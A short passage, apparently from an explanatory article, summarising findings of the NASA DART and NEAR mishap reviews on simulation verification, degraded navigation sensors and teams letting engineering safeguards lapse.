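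DART's board also said engineers should verify a simulation as rigorously as the software it tests. It found that the team had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept running but performed poorly. A receiver with a velocity error of 0.6 metres per second is harder to detect than a dead one, and it can corrupt every calculation that depends on it. The board wanted future spacecraft that approach others to have collision sensors completely independent of the main navigation.

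Both investigations also found that the teams had let safeguards lapse. NEAR's engineers were careful before launch, but during the long cruise they stopped having the spacecraft's system engineer sign critical scripts, and that engineer's requests often went unheeded. The DART team did not properly test a late change because it was under pressure to launch on time. NASA's safety office added that the DART team had failed to follow existing engineering rules, so the office recommended independent audits to check whether projects were following them.
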